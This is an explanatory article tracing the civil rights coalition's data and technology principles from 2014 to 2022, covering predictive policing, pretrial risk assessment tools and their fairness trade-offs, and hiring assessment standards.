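# The ACLU's coalition civil rights principles for data and technology

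## The 2014 principles and the coalition behind them

The *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data* are five short aims for how companies and governments should collect and use information about people. Fourteen US organisations published them on 27 February 2014, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a membership organisation that litigates and lobbies on constitutional rights. "Big data" was then the usual name for datasets too large, varied or fast-moving to analyse with older methods. The signers feared that police forces, employers, lenders and marketers were using such data in ways that would bring back forms of discrimination the law had already banned. The principles have no legal force, but the ACLU and its partners revised them in 2020 and have cited them in letters to Congress.

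Half of the fourteen signers were civil rights groups: the NAACP, the National Urban League, the National Council of La Raza, Asian Americans Advancing Justice (AAJC), the NOW Foundation, ColorOfChange and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an umbrella body for over 240 national organisations. The other half worked on media policy, technology, good government and civil liberties: the Center for Media Justice, Free Press, the National Hispanic Media Coalition, Public Knowledge, the New America Foundation's Open Technology Institute, Common Cause and the ACLU. Wade Henderson, then president of the Leadership Conference, was their spokesman. The signers claimed in the Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014) that national civil rights organisations had never before spoken publicly about what privacy and big data meant for communities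 of colour, women and other disadvantaged groups. The claim is least accurate for the ACLU, which had published reports on licence plate readers and immigration databases the year before.

The timing was related to a White House review of big data and privacy. President Barack Obama had announced the review on 17 January 2014, in a speech on reforming US signals intelligence, and his counselor John Podesta had 90 days to finish it. In *Civil Rights Coalition Releases Core Principles on Civil Rights and Privacy Online*, ColorOfChange complained that officials had sought out the technology industry and civil liberties groups but not civil rights advocates. The appendix to the review's report, the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), lists eleven of the fourteen signers, or a sister organisation, among the groups that Podesta's team met. It gives no dates for the meetings,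 so the complaint may have been fair when ColorOfChange made it.

### Four terms

An automated decision is a decision about a person made or influenced by a computer system's score, ranking or recommendation. For example, Kenexa, a hiring-analytics firm, asked applicants for call-centre and fast-food jobs how long their commute was, and gave lower scores to those with longer commutes.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. New York police reportedly did this when they drove unmarked cars with licence plate readers around mosques to record who attended.

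Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Kenexa's commute question could have that effect because people who live far from the jobs are disproportionately people of colour. Another firm, Evolv, left distance out of its scores for that reason.

An audit here means a structured examination of a system's design and results, mainly for discrimination and validity. Employers use E-Verify, a federal system, to check whether new staff may legally work. A government-funded study found that the system initially and wrongly failed to confirm 0.2% of citizens, 0.9% of permanent residents and 5.4% of other authorised noncitizens.

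All of these cases come from *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future* (Robinson and Yu, 2014), a collection of examples that the coalition's technical advisers published seven months after the principles. The signers used neither "disparate treatment" nor "disparate impact" in 2014, though the idea of disparate impact appears throughout the principles. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) presents a law professor's version of the worry that a program trained on past decisions can inherit the prejudices of the people who made them.

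### The five principles

Under "Stop High-Tech Profiling", the signers address surveillance tools that can assemble a detailed picture of a person or group. They ask for "clear limitations and robust audit mechanisms" so that the tools are used responsibly and equitably. This is weaker than the heading suggests, because it accepts that the tools will stay. The signers don't say whom the request is addressed to, but the examples in the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights and Big Data* (2014), a background note to the principles, are mostly about police and the FBI, which had been mapping American communities by race and ethnicity. The signers also don't specify what the limits should be, who would carry out the audits or who would see the results.

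The ACLU's *When Big Data Becomes a Civil Rights Problem* (2014), posted the day the principles were published, used Chicago as its leading example. It described a "heat list" of roughly 400 people whom police software had identified as the most likely to be involved in violent crime. At least one man on the list reported that a police commander had come to his door to tell him the police would be watching him, though he had committed no crime and had had no recent contact with them. The ACLU argued that using personal information to make secret determinations violates privacy, and that it is also a civil rights problem when the potential for racial bias is significant.

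The evidence of racial bias was thin then, because the criteria were secret. Robinson and Yu report that the list's designer, Miles Wernick of the Illinois Institute of Technology, denied that the programme used any racial or neighbourhood information. His denial, if true, rules out disparate treatment but not disparate impact, because the list drew on some types of arrest record and police detect more offences where they patrol more. Mayor Rahm Emanuel defended the programme by noting that none of the people in its first 60 interventions had been involved in a new felony arrest. Without a comparison group, that figure is very weak evidence that the programme worked. An audit could have provided better evidence, so the principle is of some use here, though it is vague.

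"Ensure Fairness in Automated Decisions" covers areas such as employment, health, education and lending. The signers want automated systems judged by their effect on real people, and they warn that a system blind to existing disparities can easily reinforce them. Again, they do not say who must act. They say only that independent review and other remedies "may be necessary", and they never define "fairly".

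Discounts offered by Progressive, a car insurer, show why that last gap matters. They went to drivers who installed a monitoring device and stayed off the roads late at night. Night driving does predict accidents, so the discounts made prices fit average risk better. They also made careful people on night shifts, many of them poor, pay more of the cost of other people's drunk driving. Two readers could accept the principle and still disagree about whether Progressive had broken it.

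The third aim, "Preserve Constitutional Principles", applies to government. The signers call search warrants and other independent oversight of law enforcement particularly important for communities of colour and for religious and ethnic minorities, who often face disproportionate scrutiny, and they say that government databases must not undermine privacy or freedom of association. The ACLU summarised this as a call for legal upgrades to accompany technology upgrades. The signers do not specify which databases they mean or which searches would need a warrant. This matters in cases like Hemisphere, a programme described by Robinson and Yu in which AT&T gave drug investigators access to a vast store of calling records, because a general endorsement of warrants leaves open whether investigators need one for records held by a phone company. Officials asked analysts never to mention Hemisphere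 in official documents and to issue a fresh subpoena for whatever it turned up, so that courts saw only the subpoena.

In "Enhance Individual Control of Personal Information", the signers want people to have "meaningful, flexible control" over what a corporation gathers from them, uses and shares. They also want non-public information kept from the government unless there is judicial process. This demand about government access is one of the firmer lines in the text, though "judicial process" could mean a warrant based on probable cause or a court order on some lower standard. The ACLU had marketers in mind, and cited a Senate committee's findings on lists that used race and other traits to sort "the most and least desirable consumers". The lists had names like "Ethnic Second-City Strugglers" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". The ACLU argued that such data let marketers avoid a rule that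 bars traditional lenders from using their knowledge of a customer's missed mortgage payments for marketing.

The principles do not specify whether control means consent beforehand or a chance to opt out later. There is some reason to doubt that either would help much. According to the Executive Office of the President, advertisers had by then shown an opt-out icon billions of times, but only a tiny fraction of users had used or understood it.

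"Protect People from Inaccurate Data" is the principle closest to a legal rule. The signers want governments and companies to disclose the data behind important decisions and let people correct it. Americans already had such rights over their credit reports, but not over the profiles that data brokers sold to marketers. The ACLU's example of the harm was E-Verify, which repeatedly flagged legal immigrants as ineligible to work. The errors often arose because databases shortened long names differently or kept a maiden name after a marriage. In one set of corrected errors, 94% resulted from a legal name change. Contesting a mistake could take weeks, during which some employers unlawfully cut workers' pay or delayed their training.

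The signers do not say what counts as an important decision, how quickly a correction must follow or who pays for it. They also ask for access to the data but not to the calculation based on it. A man on Chicago's heat list could have used this principle to check his arrest record without learning how the police calculated his rank.

### The Table, Upturn and the Ford Foundation

The coalition grew out of a forum that the Ford Foundation, a large US philanthropy, started in 2011. According to Ford's own account, *Lessons from the Table*, the foundation had become worried in 2010 that automated decisions were hurting marginalised communities while few civil society groups had the expertise to respond. The forum, which became the Civil Rights, Privacy and Technology Table, initially brought together four civil rights organisations and six that worked on media justice or technology. Eight of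 those ten signed the 2014 principles. The other six signers all appear, some through an affiliated foundation, on Ford's list of members who joined later.

The Leadership Conference's education fund hosted monthly meetings in Washington. Ford commissioned polling on surprise phone bills and the price of calls from prison, and none of the early work concerned algorithms. Members travelled together to watch focus groups in Atlanta, Chicago and New York, and in 2012 they went on a retreat in rural Maine. All this was meant to build trust between organisations with different habits. Consultants then supplied research and helped members draft joint statements, including the civil rights principles. Ford is describing its own project and is generous about the results, but it also reports that small groups struggled to find staff time and that some grassroots organisations were frustrated by the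 attention to legal details.

Robinson + Yu, the Washington firm that later became Upturn, gave the coalition technical advice but did not sign the principles. In their September 2014 report, David Robinson, Harlan Yu and Aaron Rieke state that they "served as technical advisors to that coalition", and they do not claim to have written the principles. The firm still had close links to the coalition. Ford paid for the report, Henderson wrote the foreword, and Chris Calabrese of the ACLU and Corrine Yu of the Leadership Conference commented on drafts.

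### EPIC's petition and the ACLU's comments

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, did not sign the principles either. On 10 February 2014, seventeen days before the principles came out, EPIC and 24 other organisations had separately petitioned the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to open the review to public comment. The ACLU, the Center for Media Justice, Free Press and the Open Technology Institute were the only groups to sign both documents. The petition, *Big Data and the Future of Privacy* (2014), listed six questions for the public, covering potential harms, the adequacy of existing law, transparency, technical safeguards, the experience of other countries and future trends. It did not mention race or discrimination.

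The White House opened a comment period on 4 March and received 76 submissions. Its five questions overlapped with the petition's on the state of the law, technology and international experience. The White House did not ask EPIC's question about whether companies and agencies should publish their algorithms.

The ACLU's *Big Data RFI* (2014), a submission dated 31 March, gives a good idea of how the organisation regarded the principles. It begins with specific requests. The ACLU wanted the administration to endorse the USA Freedom Act, a bill against bulk collection of phone records, and to support a warrant requirement for stored email. It asked for the release of draft language for a consumer privacy law. It also wanted the Justice Department to unseal old surveillance orders, and agencies to publish privacy assessments of the commercial databases they used. The five principles come later,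 under "Future Areas of Investigation", where the ACLU calls them an attempt at an "intellectual framework" and repeats the heat list, E-Verify and marketing examples. On discrimination, it proposed no rule but asked the review team to consider those examples when deciding where to look next.

### What the White House took up

Podesta's group published its report on 1 May. In their covering letter to Obama, the group's leaders called it a significant finding that "big data analytics have the potential to eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in housing, credit, employment, health, education and the marketplace. Like the coalition, they used impact as the test for discrimination. They recommended that the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission build up enough technical expertise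 to spot practices with a discriminatory impact on protected classes, and plan how to investigate and resolve violations.

A footnote on page 46 cites the principles to support a sentence about the civil rights community's fear of digital "redlining", a term taken from banks' old practice of drawing lines around neighbourhoods and refusing to lend inside them. The footnote credits the groups with raising a concern but doesn't adopt any of the five aims.

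The way discrimination entered the review is better evidence of influence. In his instructions to Podesta, Obama had mentioned privacy, security, international norms and the free flow of information, but not discrimination. In April, PBS carried a report that discrimination had emerged as an unexpected concern during officials' meetings with business leaders and privacy advocates. Civil rights leaders had told officials about employers who mapped where applicants lived and rated them on it. The principles were part of that effort, and nobody can now separate their effect from that of the conversations.

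The coalition and Podesta's group disagreed on some points. The coalition wanted individuals to have more control over their data, while Podesta's group doubted that notice and consent were still enough and leaned towards regulating how organisations use data once they hold it. For data brokers, the group proposed a common website with opt-outs, which fell well short of a right to correct the record. It was also less critical of E-Verify, stressing that the great majority of results were accurate and that initial mismatches had fallen over five years by 60% for citizens and 30% for noncitizens. Because the citizens' rate fell faster, however, a noncitizen's risk of a mismatch relative to a citizen's rose by three-quarters.

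Calabrese was still pleased. He told McKenzie (2014), in *Where the White House "Big Data" Report Falls Short*, that it was huge for the White House even to acknowledge the potential for discrimination, but added that "reports are not going to be enough". Seeta Peña Gangadharan of the Open Technology Institute asked what it would take for the government to carry out a real disparate impact analysis. Robinson + Yu were due to present their examples at a Federal Trade Commission workshop on big data and exclusion on 15 September, according to the Leadership Conference's *New Report Highlights Where Big Data and Civil Rights Intersect* (2014).

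### Too general to enforce?

According to the ACLU, the principles were meant to influence the "intellectual debate" over data and civil rights and to guide what the signers themselves did next. The signers never offered them as a draft law, and no court or agency could enforce them. They contain no penalty, deadline or regulator, and a company could endorse all five without changing a product. The Ford Foundation gives a practical reason for the loose wording: a forum like the Table is good at finding "high-level points of consensus" among organisations that still disagree on the details. A text that defined fairness, or specified exactly when police need a warrant, would probably have had fewer than fourteen signers. The principles did well as a contribution to debate, reaching a White House report within nine weeks.

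The defence is weaker when advocates use the principles to judge legislation, as EPIC (2019) and 43 other groups did when they told Congress that any privacy law must be consistent with them. A legislator could reasonably reply that almost any bill meets that standard. Robinson + Yu had met a milder form of this problem in 2014. After the principles came out, policymakers, advocates and company leaders wanted to know exactly how and where big data became a civil rights issue, and the firm wrote its September report to begin to answer them.

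## Predictive policing, bail algorithms and the 2020 revision

Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. On 31 August 2016, 17 organisations published a joint statement on its use by US police. Nine of them, including the ACLU, the NAACP and the Leadership Conference, had signed the 2014 principles. Free Press, another of the nine, wrote in *Sounding the Alarm on Predictive Policing* (Common Dreams, 2016) that the Leadership Conference had mobilised the group. Upturn, formerly Robinson + Yu, helped draft the statement but again did not sign.

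The signers' main argument, set out in the ACLU's *Predictive Policing Today* (2016), is that police records reflect where people call the police and where officers spend their time, as well as where crime happens. A burglary usually enters the records because a victim reports it, and a drug sale because an officer sees it. If officers have patrolled one neighbourhood heavily, it will have more recorded crime than another with just as many offences, and a program trained on the records will rank it higher. Police then go back, find more offences and add them to the data used for the next forecast, so the ranking can stay high whatever the true level of crime. Ezekiel Edwards of the ACLU stated this conclusion in the title of his article for the launch, *Predictive Policing Software Is More Accurate at Predicting Policing Than Predicting Crime* (2016).

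The best-known demonstration of the feedback loop in predictive policing is a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* (2026), they fed Oakland's drug-arrest records into an algorithm like that of PredPol, then a leading vendor, and it concentrated patrols in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Drug arrests are the strongest case for the loop because they depend heavily on where officers look. PredPol designed its software to forecast property crime, which victims often report themselves, so the loop should be weaker there.

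The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reported an analysis of more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions, which found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. The finding can't show how much of the difference came from biased records and how much from crime. According to The Markup, PredPol had long told critics that its algorithm used no race data and so could not violate civil rights. This defence, like the one made for Chicago's heat list, answers a charge of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact.

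### The six points of 2016

The signers' first concern was transparency. They wanted vendors and police to disclose what data a system used, what it was meant to predict and how officers would act on the result. They also wanted independent experts to test any new system before police deployed it at scale. Some vendors had asked departments to accept gag clauses or to promise to spend officers' time resisting public records requests.

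The second and fourth points were about how police use forecasts. Most systems tracked the reported crime rate but not other goals, such as building trust or using less force. Departments used the output to step up enforcement, when they could have used it to direct job training, education or health services.

The third point concerned the constitutional rule that police may stop someone only on reasonable suspicion specific to that person. The signers argued that a computer's judgement adds nothing to the facts that produced it, so if a program flags a man because of two facts, an officer may rely on those facts but may not count the flag as a third.

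Fifth, the signers proposed that police use prediction to identify officers at risk of misconduct. Experience in Chicago and elsewhere had shown that misconduct follows consistent patterns, and that training and support for these officers can prevent it. One could object that misconduct records are also incomplete, because they depend on who complains and whom supervisors investigate. The signers would presumably reply that mistakes do less harm here, since a wrongly flagged officer gets some extra training, while armed police may visit a wrongly flagged resident.

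In the last point, the signers demanded continuous public audits of disparate impact, with results broken down by race and neighbourhood, and action on any disparities found. This is much more specific than the "robust audit mechanisms" of 2014. The signers did not ask for a ban or a moratorium, but Edwards, speaking for the ACLU, wanted police to "hit pause" until they had dealt with the coalition's concerns.

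Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern*, released the same day, found that at least 20 of the 50 largest US police forces had used a predictive policing system and at least 11 more were considering one. Upturn could find only one city, Chicago, with any policy governing the system's use. It knew of two rigorous independent studies, both from the RAND Corporation. RAND concluded that an early version of Chicago's heat list did not appear to have reduced gun violence, and found no statistical evidence that a program in Shreveport, Louisiana, had reduced crime "as implemented". A trial can fail because of poor implementation as well as poor forecasts. Several studies by the tools' developers did find a benefit.

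Later evidence has been worse for the commercial products but better for some other uses of crime data. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, which found that they almost never matched reported crime. It also cites good results for risk terrain modelling, an open method that maps features like liquor stores and vacant buildings, and for focused deterrence, in which police warn the people at highest risk of violence and offer them social services. R Street concludes that police should adopt prediction cautiously. Both methods fit the coalition's fourth point fairly well, since their success depends on what agencies do about the forecast.

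### The 2018 statement on pretrial tools

In much of the United States, a judge can require an accused person to put up money to stay out of jail before trial. Poor people often can't pay this money bail. By 2018 many jurisdictions were turning to pretrial risk assessment as a substitute. A typical tool takes facts such as past convictions and missed court dates, compares the accused with people in old records, and rates the risk that the accused will miss court or be re-arrested, using a score or a label like "high risk."

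The coalition published its statement on these tools, the Leadership Conference's *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, on 30 July 2018. It lists 119 signers, seven times as many as in 2016, including the ACLU, the NAACP and about twenty local bail funds. Upturn helped with the research and drafting but again did not sign.

The signers took a position on two levels. Their first preference was for jurisdictions to end secured money bail and release most accused people without using the tools at all. Knowing that many courts already had them, they then set out six conditions to limit the harm:

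- The tool must help to reduce racial disparities, and the people running it must test ways to correct for biased historical data.
- It must never recommend detention. If it does not recommend immediate release, it may only trigger a hearing.
- Courts must hold an individual, adversarial hearing before they detain anyone or impose supervision, and detention requires at least clear and convincing evidence.
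- The design must be public, including the weights and cut-offs, and defence lawyers must be able to challenge a client's score.
- Forecasts must state the chance of success and cover only the life of the case. A tool might report that similar people had an 80% likelihood of making every court date.
- Local people must have a say in the design and oversight, and independent data scientists must revalidate the tool at least once a year.

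The condition on hearings applies even where a court uses no tool. If a tool did not measurably reduce the number of people in jail, the signers also wanted jurisdictions to withdraw it until they had recalibrated it.

This approach risks letting a county cite the conditions to present its tool as approved by civil rights groups. The signers are protected by how strict the conditions are, since a tool that met them all could do little except speed up release.

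The Leadership Conference's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns* adds an example from the Brooklyn Community Bail Fund. New York's tool had rated 88% of the fund's clients a moderate to high flight risk and had not recommended them for release, yet 95% made all their court dates. The fund had helped these people, so the rate may be lower in the general population, but the example shows how little actual risk a "risk" label can represent.

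### Why two measures of fairness conflict

The signers wanted no racial group to bear an "undue burden" of a tool's errors. They named two measures of fairness and left each jurisdiction to choose one or a combination. Predictive parity means that the same share of flagged people in every group go on to be re-arrested. Error rate balance means that, in every group, the tool flags the same share of the people who would not be re-arrested and misses the same share of those who would.

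The two usually conflict. Suppose a court releases two groups of 1,000 people, and police re-arrest 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who are re-arrested, and 60% of the people it flags are re-arrested.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Re-arrests | 500 | 200 |
| Flags | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
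| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 |
| People with no re-arrest | 500 | 800 |
| Wrong flags as a share of people with no re-arrest | 40% | 10% |

The tool satisfies predictive parity because 60% of its flags are correct in both groups. But among people who would have stayed out of trouble, those in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second.

This is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be a group's re-arrest rate, *c* the share of re-arrested people whom the tool catches, and *v* the share of flags that are right. Then the rate of wrong flags among people with no re-arrest is

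*c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *c* and *v* both at 0.6, the first two terms multiply to 0.4. The last term is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so the wrong-flag rates are 40% and 10%. If *c* and *v* are the same in both groups, these rates can match only if the re-arrest rates match or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. To lower the first group's rate to 10% while still catching 300 people, the tool could make only 50 wrong flags. Its flags would then be right 86% of the time in that group and 60% in the other, so the tool would no longer have predictive parity.

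A jurisdiction therefore has to decide which inequality to accept. The signers' phrase about the burden of errors suggests error rate balance, but a county that chose predictive parity would also comply with their text.

Neither measure helps if the re-arrest rates are distorted. Robinson and Koepke, two Upturn researchers, give the example of New York City in their brief *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019). The city was rebuilding its tool on data from 2009 to 2015, and courts had held its arrest practices unconstitutional for parts of that period. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a tool that predicts arrests perfectly can still be wrong about who is dangerous.

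### The public defenders' case

Some defence lawyers supported the tools. On 10 May 2017 five defenders' organisations, including the National Association for Public Defense (NAPD) and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), called for all jurisdictions to use validated tools, meaning tools whose forecasts had been checked against what happened. In NAPD's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, they compared the tools with the existing system, in which judges set higher bail for Black defendants than for white defendants and released them on their own recognisance less often. They argued that concerns about bias should guide how courts use the tools but should not deter their use.

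The tools' defenders also cited figures from three states. New Jersey, which had adopted a statewide tool, was releasing people in 90% of cases. In Multnomah County, Oregon, the release rate for Black youths at initial screening rose from 44% to 51% after the county adopted a tool. In Kentucky, Black and white defendants with the same risk level missed court or were re-arrested at almost the same rates. The defenders wanted safeguards too, and the coalition's 2018 text repeats some of them almost word for word, including the demand for regular data on release by race.

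Robinson and Koepke answered each part of this case. The Kentucky result is a form of predictive parity, so a tool can achieve it and still wrongly flag Black defendants much more often. The release figures are hard to interpret because jurisdictions usually adopt a tool along with other reforms, and a 2019 review found only weak evidence that tools reduce incarceration. Courts could also get results without scoring, for example by automatically releasing people accused of misdemeanours, or by sending reminders, which can cut missed court dates by up to a third. But they conceded that no evidence showed that the tools made the public less safe, and that there was too little research to say in general whether the tools reduced jailing or racial disparities. The defenders' comparison with money bail is therefore still a good argument where a tool is the only alternative.

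The day after the coalition's statement, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which developed the widely used Public Safety Assessment, replied that such tools only give judges information they may ignore. Some evidence suggests that judges don't ignore it. Robinson and Koepke cite Bo Cowgill's study of COMPAS, a commercial tool, which found that crossing the threshold from low to medium risk on the general scale added about two weeks of detention. Crossing that threshold on the violence scale added two months for Black defendants and had no statistically significant effect for white defendants.

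In March 2019, the defenders' groups (ACCD, Gideon's Promise, NAPD, NACDL and NLADA) changed their position on pretrial risk assessment tools. Their *Joint Statement* (2019) no longer called for the tools to be used everywhere and left the decision to local defenders and affected communities. It cited "many thoughtful concerns" raised since 2017 but did not name the coalition.

### Both kinds of tool in 2025 and 2026

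Standalone predictive policing has mostly receded. Chicago ended its heat list in 2019, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and a European Union ban on forecasting crime by profiling individuals took effect in February 2025, according to the R Street Institute. But SoundThinking, a police technology company, took over PredPol's customers and now includes prediction in a larger set of products. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (Spitler, 2026) reports that police are still offered Palantir's Gotham platform as a way to pinpoint likely crime locations. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page carried a 404 Media finding that Border Patrol units were analyzing Americans' financial activity and passing leads to local police, who stopped drivers they did not suspect of any specific crime. This practice is very close to what the coalition's third point was meant to prevent.

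Pretrial tools have persisted more than predictive policing tools. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2022) wrote in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that many jurisdictions used them even though prominent organisations had reversed their support. In 2026 NACDL still directed lawyers to information on instruments "currently in use" and to the 2019 statement.

### Who wrote the 2020 principles

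The coalition published its revised general principles on 21 October 2020. Open MIC's *Civil Rights Leaders Announce Principles to Protect Civil Rights and Technology* (2020) lists 26 signers. Twelve of the original fourteen signed again, two under new names. The National Urban League and the NOW Foundation did not. Upturn signed for the first time, after years of advising and drafting. EPIC is not on the launch list.

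No announcement names a lead author. The Leadership Conference wrote only that dozens of groups had "joined together", and Open MIC wrote that "advocates designed" the principles. A November 2020 letter to the incoming administration's review teams, published by Access Now (2020), credits the Civil Rights, Privacy and Technology Table, the forum that the Leadership Conference's education fund hosted. The Leadership Conference attributes the principles to itself "and other signatories" in *Civil Rights Design Labs* (2025). The Table most likely produced the revision, with the Leadership Conference as convener, but this evidence doesn't establish who wrote the text.

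### What changed from 2014

| 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|
| Stop High-Tech Profiling | Ending High-Tech Profiling |
| Ensure Fairness in Automated Decisions | Ensuring Justice in Automated Decisions |
| Preserve Constitutional Principles | Preserving Constitutional Principles |
| (none) | Ensuring that Technology Serves People Historically Subject to Discrimination |
| Enhance Individual Control of Personal Information | Defining Responsible Use of Personal Information and Enhancing Individual Rights |
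| Protect People from Inaccurate Data | (none) |
| (none) | Making Systems Transparent and Accountable |

The 2020 revision is firmer in tone from the start. The *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data* introduced its list with "We aim to", while the revision said that the principles "must be upheld" and that new legal protections were urgently needed. The revision also removed a sentence calling new kinds of data essential for documenting inequality.

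The largest change is that three passages now reject some technology outright. On profiling, the signers added that some surveillance technologies "should simply never be deployed", and they now ask for limits and audits only in "other cases". On automated decisions, they wrote that in many cases it is best to "not use automated tools in high-stakes decisions at all". In the broadest passage, on transparency, they wrote that nobody should use a new, invasive technology "under any circumstance" if careful examination reveals that it threatens civil rights and civil liberties. They don't say who would carry out the examination or how serious the threat must be. Read literally, this passage would rule out many tools that the first principle would allow with safeguards.

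The preference for not using a tool resembles the first level of the 2018 statement, but the signers did not attribute the change to their earlier work. Open MIC lists COVID-19, hate-based violence, surveillance, and disinformation aimed at voters as other pressures.

The signers added equal protection and due process under the constitutional heading, along with a demand that governments not compel companies to build technology that undermines basic rights. In the new fourth principle, they ask for benefits as well as protection from harm, including better internet access and close consultation with the people most affected.

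The changes on personal information are less clearly an improvement. The new heading pairs responsible use with individual rights, and the signers call for baseline protections covering both the first use of data and later ones, which would leave individuals with less to do to protect themselves. But they dropped the request for "meaningful, flexible control" and didn't name any individual right under the heading. They also dropped their statement that non-public information should not reach the government without judicial process. They noted that companies sell personal data to the government but didn't repeat the call for judicial process.

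The 2020 revision also drops the separate principle on inaccurate data, which included a right to see and correct the underlying record. It calls instead for clear information about what data governments and companies collect and how they use it, and for a fair appeals process for any technology with a consequential effect on people's lives. An appeal could cover more than a correction, since a man on Chicago's heat list could contest his rank as well as his arrest record. But he would first have to know that the list had affected him, whereas the 2014 text would have entitled him to check the data behind it.

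## Hiring tests and the demands on employers and vendors

Hiring is the field where the coalition came closest to turning its general principles into law, or at least a draft law. The work began with *Help Wanted*, a 2018 study in which Upturn surveyed the predictive tools that employers used at every stage of hiring, from targeted job adverts through games and video interviews to background checks. *The Future of Work*, a letter from Upturn and the Leadership Conference to a House subcommittee (Rieke, Duarte and Janardan, 2020), summarised the finding that predictions based on past hiring decisions could reproduce old inequities at each stage, even when designers had deliberately left out race, gender and age.

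Upturn then looked at what applicants for low-paid work encounter. For *Essential Work*, Rieke, Janardan and colleagues applied between January 2020 and March 2021 for one entry-level job at each of 15 companies with more than 200,000 US employees. They used an author's real name and a generic résumé, and recorded each step and its web traffic.

Five of the companies (Amazon, CVS, Home Depot, Walgreens and Walmart) gave applicants tests during the online application, and all five included personality questions. Some of the other tests resembled the work, such as Walmart's exercise in counting out change. The personality questions were harder to connect with a job. Home Depot asked applicants whether littering would bother them less in a dirty park than in a clean one, and CVS made them choose whether they value questioning authority or always do what a manager says. Only Walmart reported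 a test result, telling the applicant that they had failed but not which test.

The researchers submitted only one application per company, so they couldn't tell whether a company treated groups differently, and they couldn't see how the answers were scored. They gave this as a reason for regulators and employers to examine the tests themselves. Their evidence that personality tests discriminate was suggestive at best. It included charges that Roland Behm filed in 2012 against Kroger and other employers. His son Kyle, who had bipolar disorder, had learned from a friend that a Kroger pharmacy rejected him because of a personality test. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, took no public action on the charges.

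### The five hiring principles

In October 2019 Upturn, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and two partners brought together about 50 computer scientists, psychologists, employment lawyers and advocates to discuss hiring algorithms. The letter sent to the House subcommittee four months later contained early versions of five principles. In July 2020, 26 organisations, including the ACLU and Upturn, signed the final text, the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Principles for Hiring Assessment Technologies*. Upturn signed the revised general principles three months later.

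Under "Nondiscrimination", the signers warned that deleting demographic data from a model is not enough, because a program can find substitutes for it. They particularly doubted facial and voice analysis, which they said was inaccurate for people of colour, people with non-native accents and transgender people, but they did not ask for a ban.

"Job-Relatedness" means a test should measure skills that matter for the job. The signers wanted employers to first study what the job requires, instead of letting software search for traits their current staff happen to share.

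"Notice and Explanation" partly protects disabled applicants, who can't ask for extra time if they don't know that a test involves a timed game. The signers also wanted applicants to get feedback on how they did, and pointed out that American lenders already have to give standardised reasons when they turn someone down.

Under "Auditing", the coalition asked for tests to be checked before and after they come into use, preferably by outsiders, with the methods and results published. It admitted that comparing pass rates is unlikely to reveal how a test affects a person with a particular disability, because disabilities vary so much.

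With the last principle, "Oversight and Accountability", the signers wanted to let regulators investigate without waiting for a complaint. The EEOC can demand evidence only after someone has filed a charge, and rejected applicants rarely know enough to file one.

These demands are more precise than "Ensure Fairness in Automated Decisions", and the signers finally named employers, employment agencies, and the vendors that build and sell the tests as the parties who must act. But they set no threshold for a discriminatory result and no penalty.

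### The 2022 Standards

Over the next two years, cities and states considered a growing number of laws on hiring technology, and the coalition thought many of them ignored or undermined its principles. Six organisations responded by writing their own model rules: the ACLU, the Leadership Conference, Upturn, the National Women's Law Center, the American Association of People with Disabilities and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy group. They published the rules in December 2022 as the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022).

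The rules apply to a selection procedure, a term for any test, score or screen used to choose among candidates or workers, if it meets three conditions:

- A vendor or other employment agency sells or distributes it, or it assesses at least 100 workers a year.
- Its output comes mainly from an automated or standardised process.
- That output plays some part in an employment decision, even if a human makes the final choice.

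The rules therefore cover a multiple-choice test on paper but not a manager's unstructured interview, although the interview may well be more biased than either kind of test. An employer could escape most of the rules by going back to judging candidates by gut feeling. The rules address this only in part, by having the auditor examine an employer's existing practices for bias before the employer adopts a new procedure.

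An independent auditor, licensed by the enforcement agency, would have to examine each procedure before its first use and at least once a year afterwards. The auditor would assess it separately for each "position", meaning a particular job at a particular employer. If 50 employers each used a vendor's test for four jobs, auditors would have to assess it for 200 positions every year. That would be expensive, but a test that suits warehouse staff may be useless for pharmacists, and a general audit would not reveal this.

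If the auditor finds that a procedure disadvantages a protected group, the employer would have to either remove the disadvantage or show that the procedure is the least discriminatory valid way to measure the essential functions of the job. Employers would also need clearance from the enforcement agency before using any automated procedure, so they would bear the burden of proof before anyone has been rejected.

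Before a test, candidates would receive a short, plain-language disclosure of what it measures, how that relates to the job, how to ask for an accommodation and where to find summaries of the audits. Applicants could opt out of an automated test and have a person or a non-automated test assess them instead, "on equal footing" with everyone else. The hiring principles leave open how an employer should compare a computer's score with a recruiter's opinion. Rejected candidates would get an explanation and a chance to correct errors, and a person would have to read the corrections before the decision became final. These provisions restore, for hiring, much of the right to correct data that the coalition dropped from its general principles in 2020.

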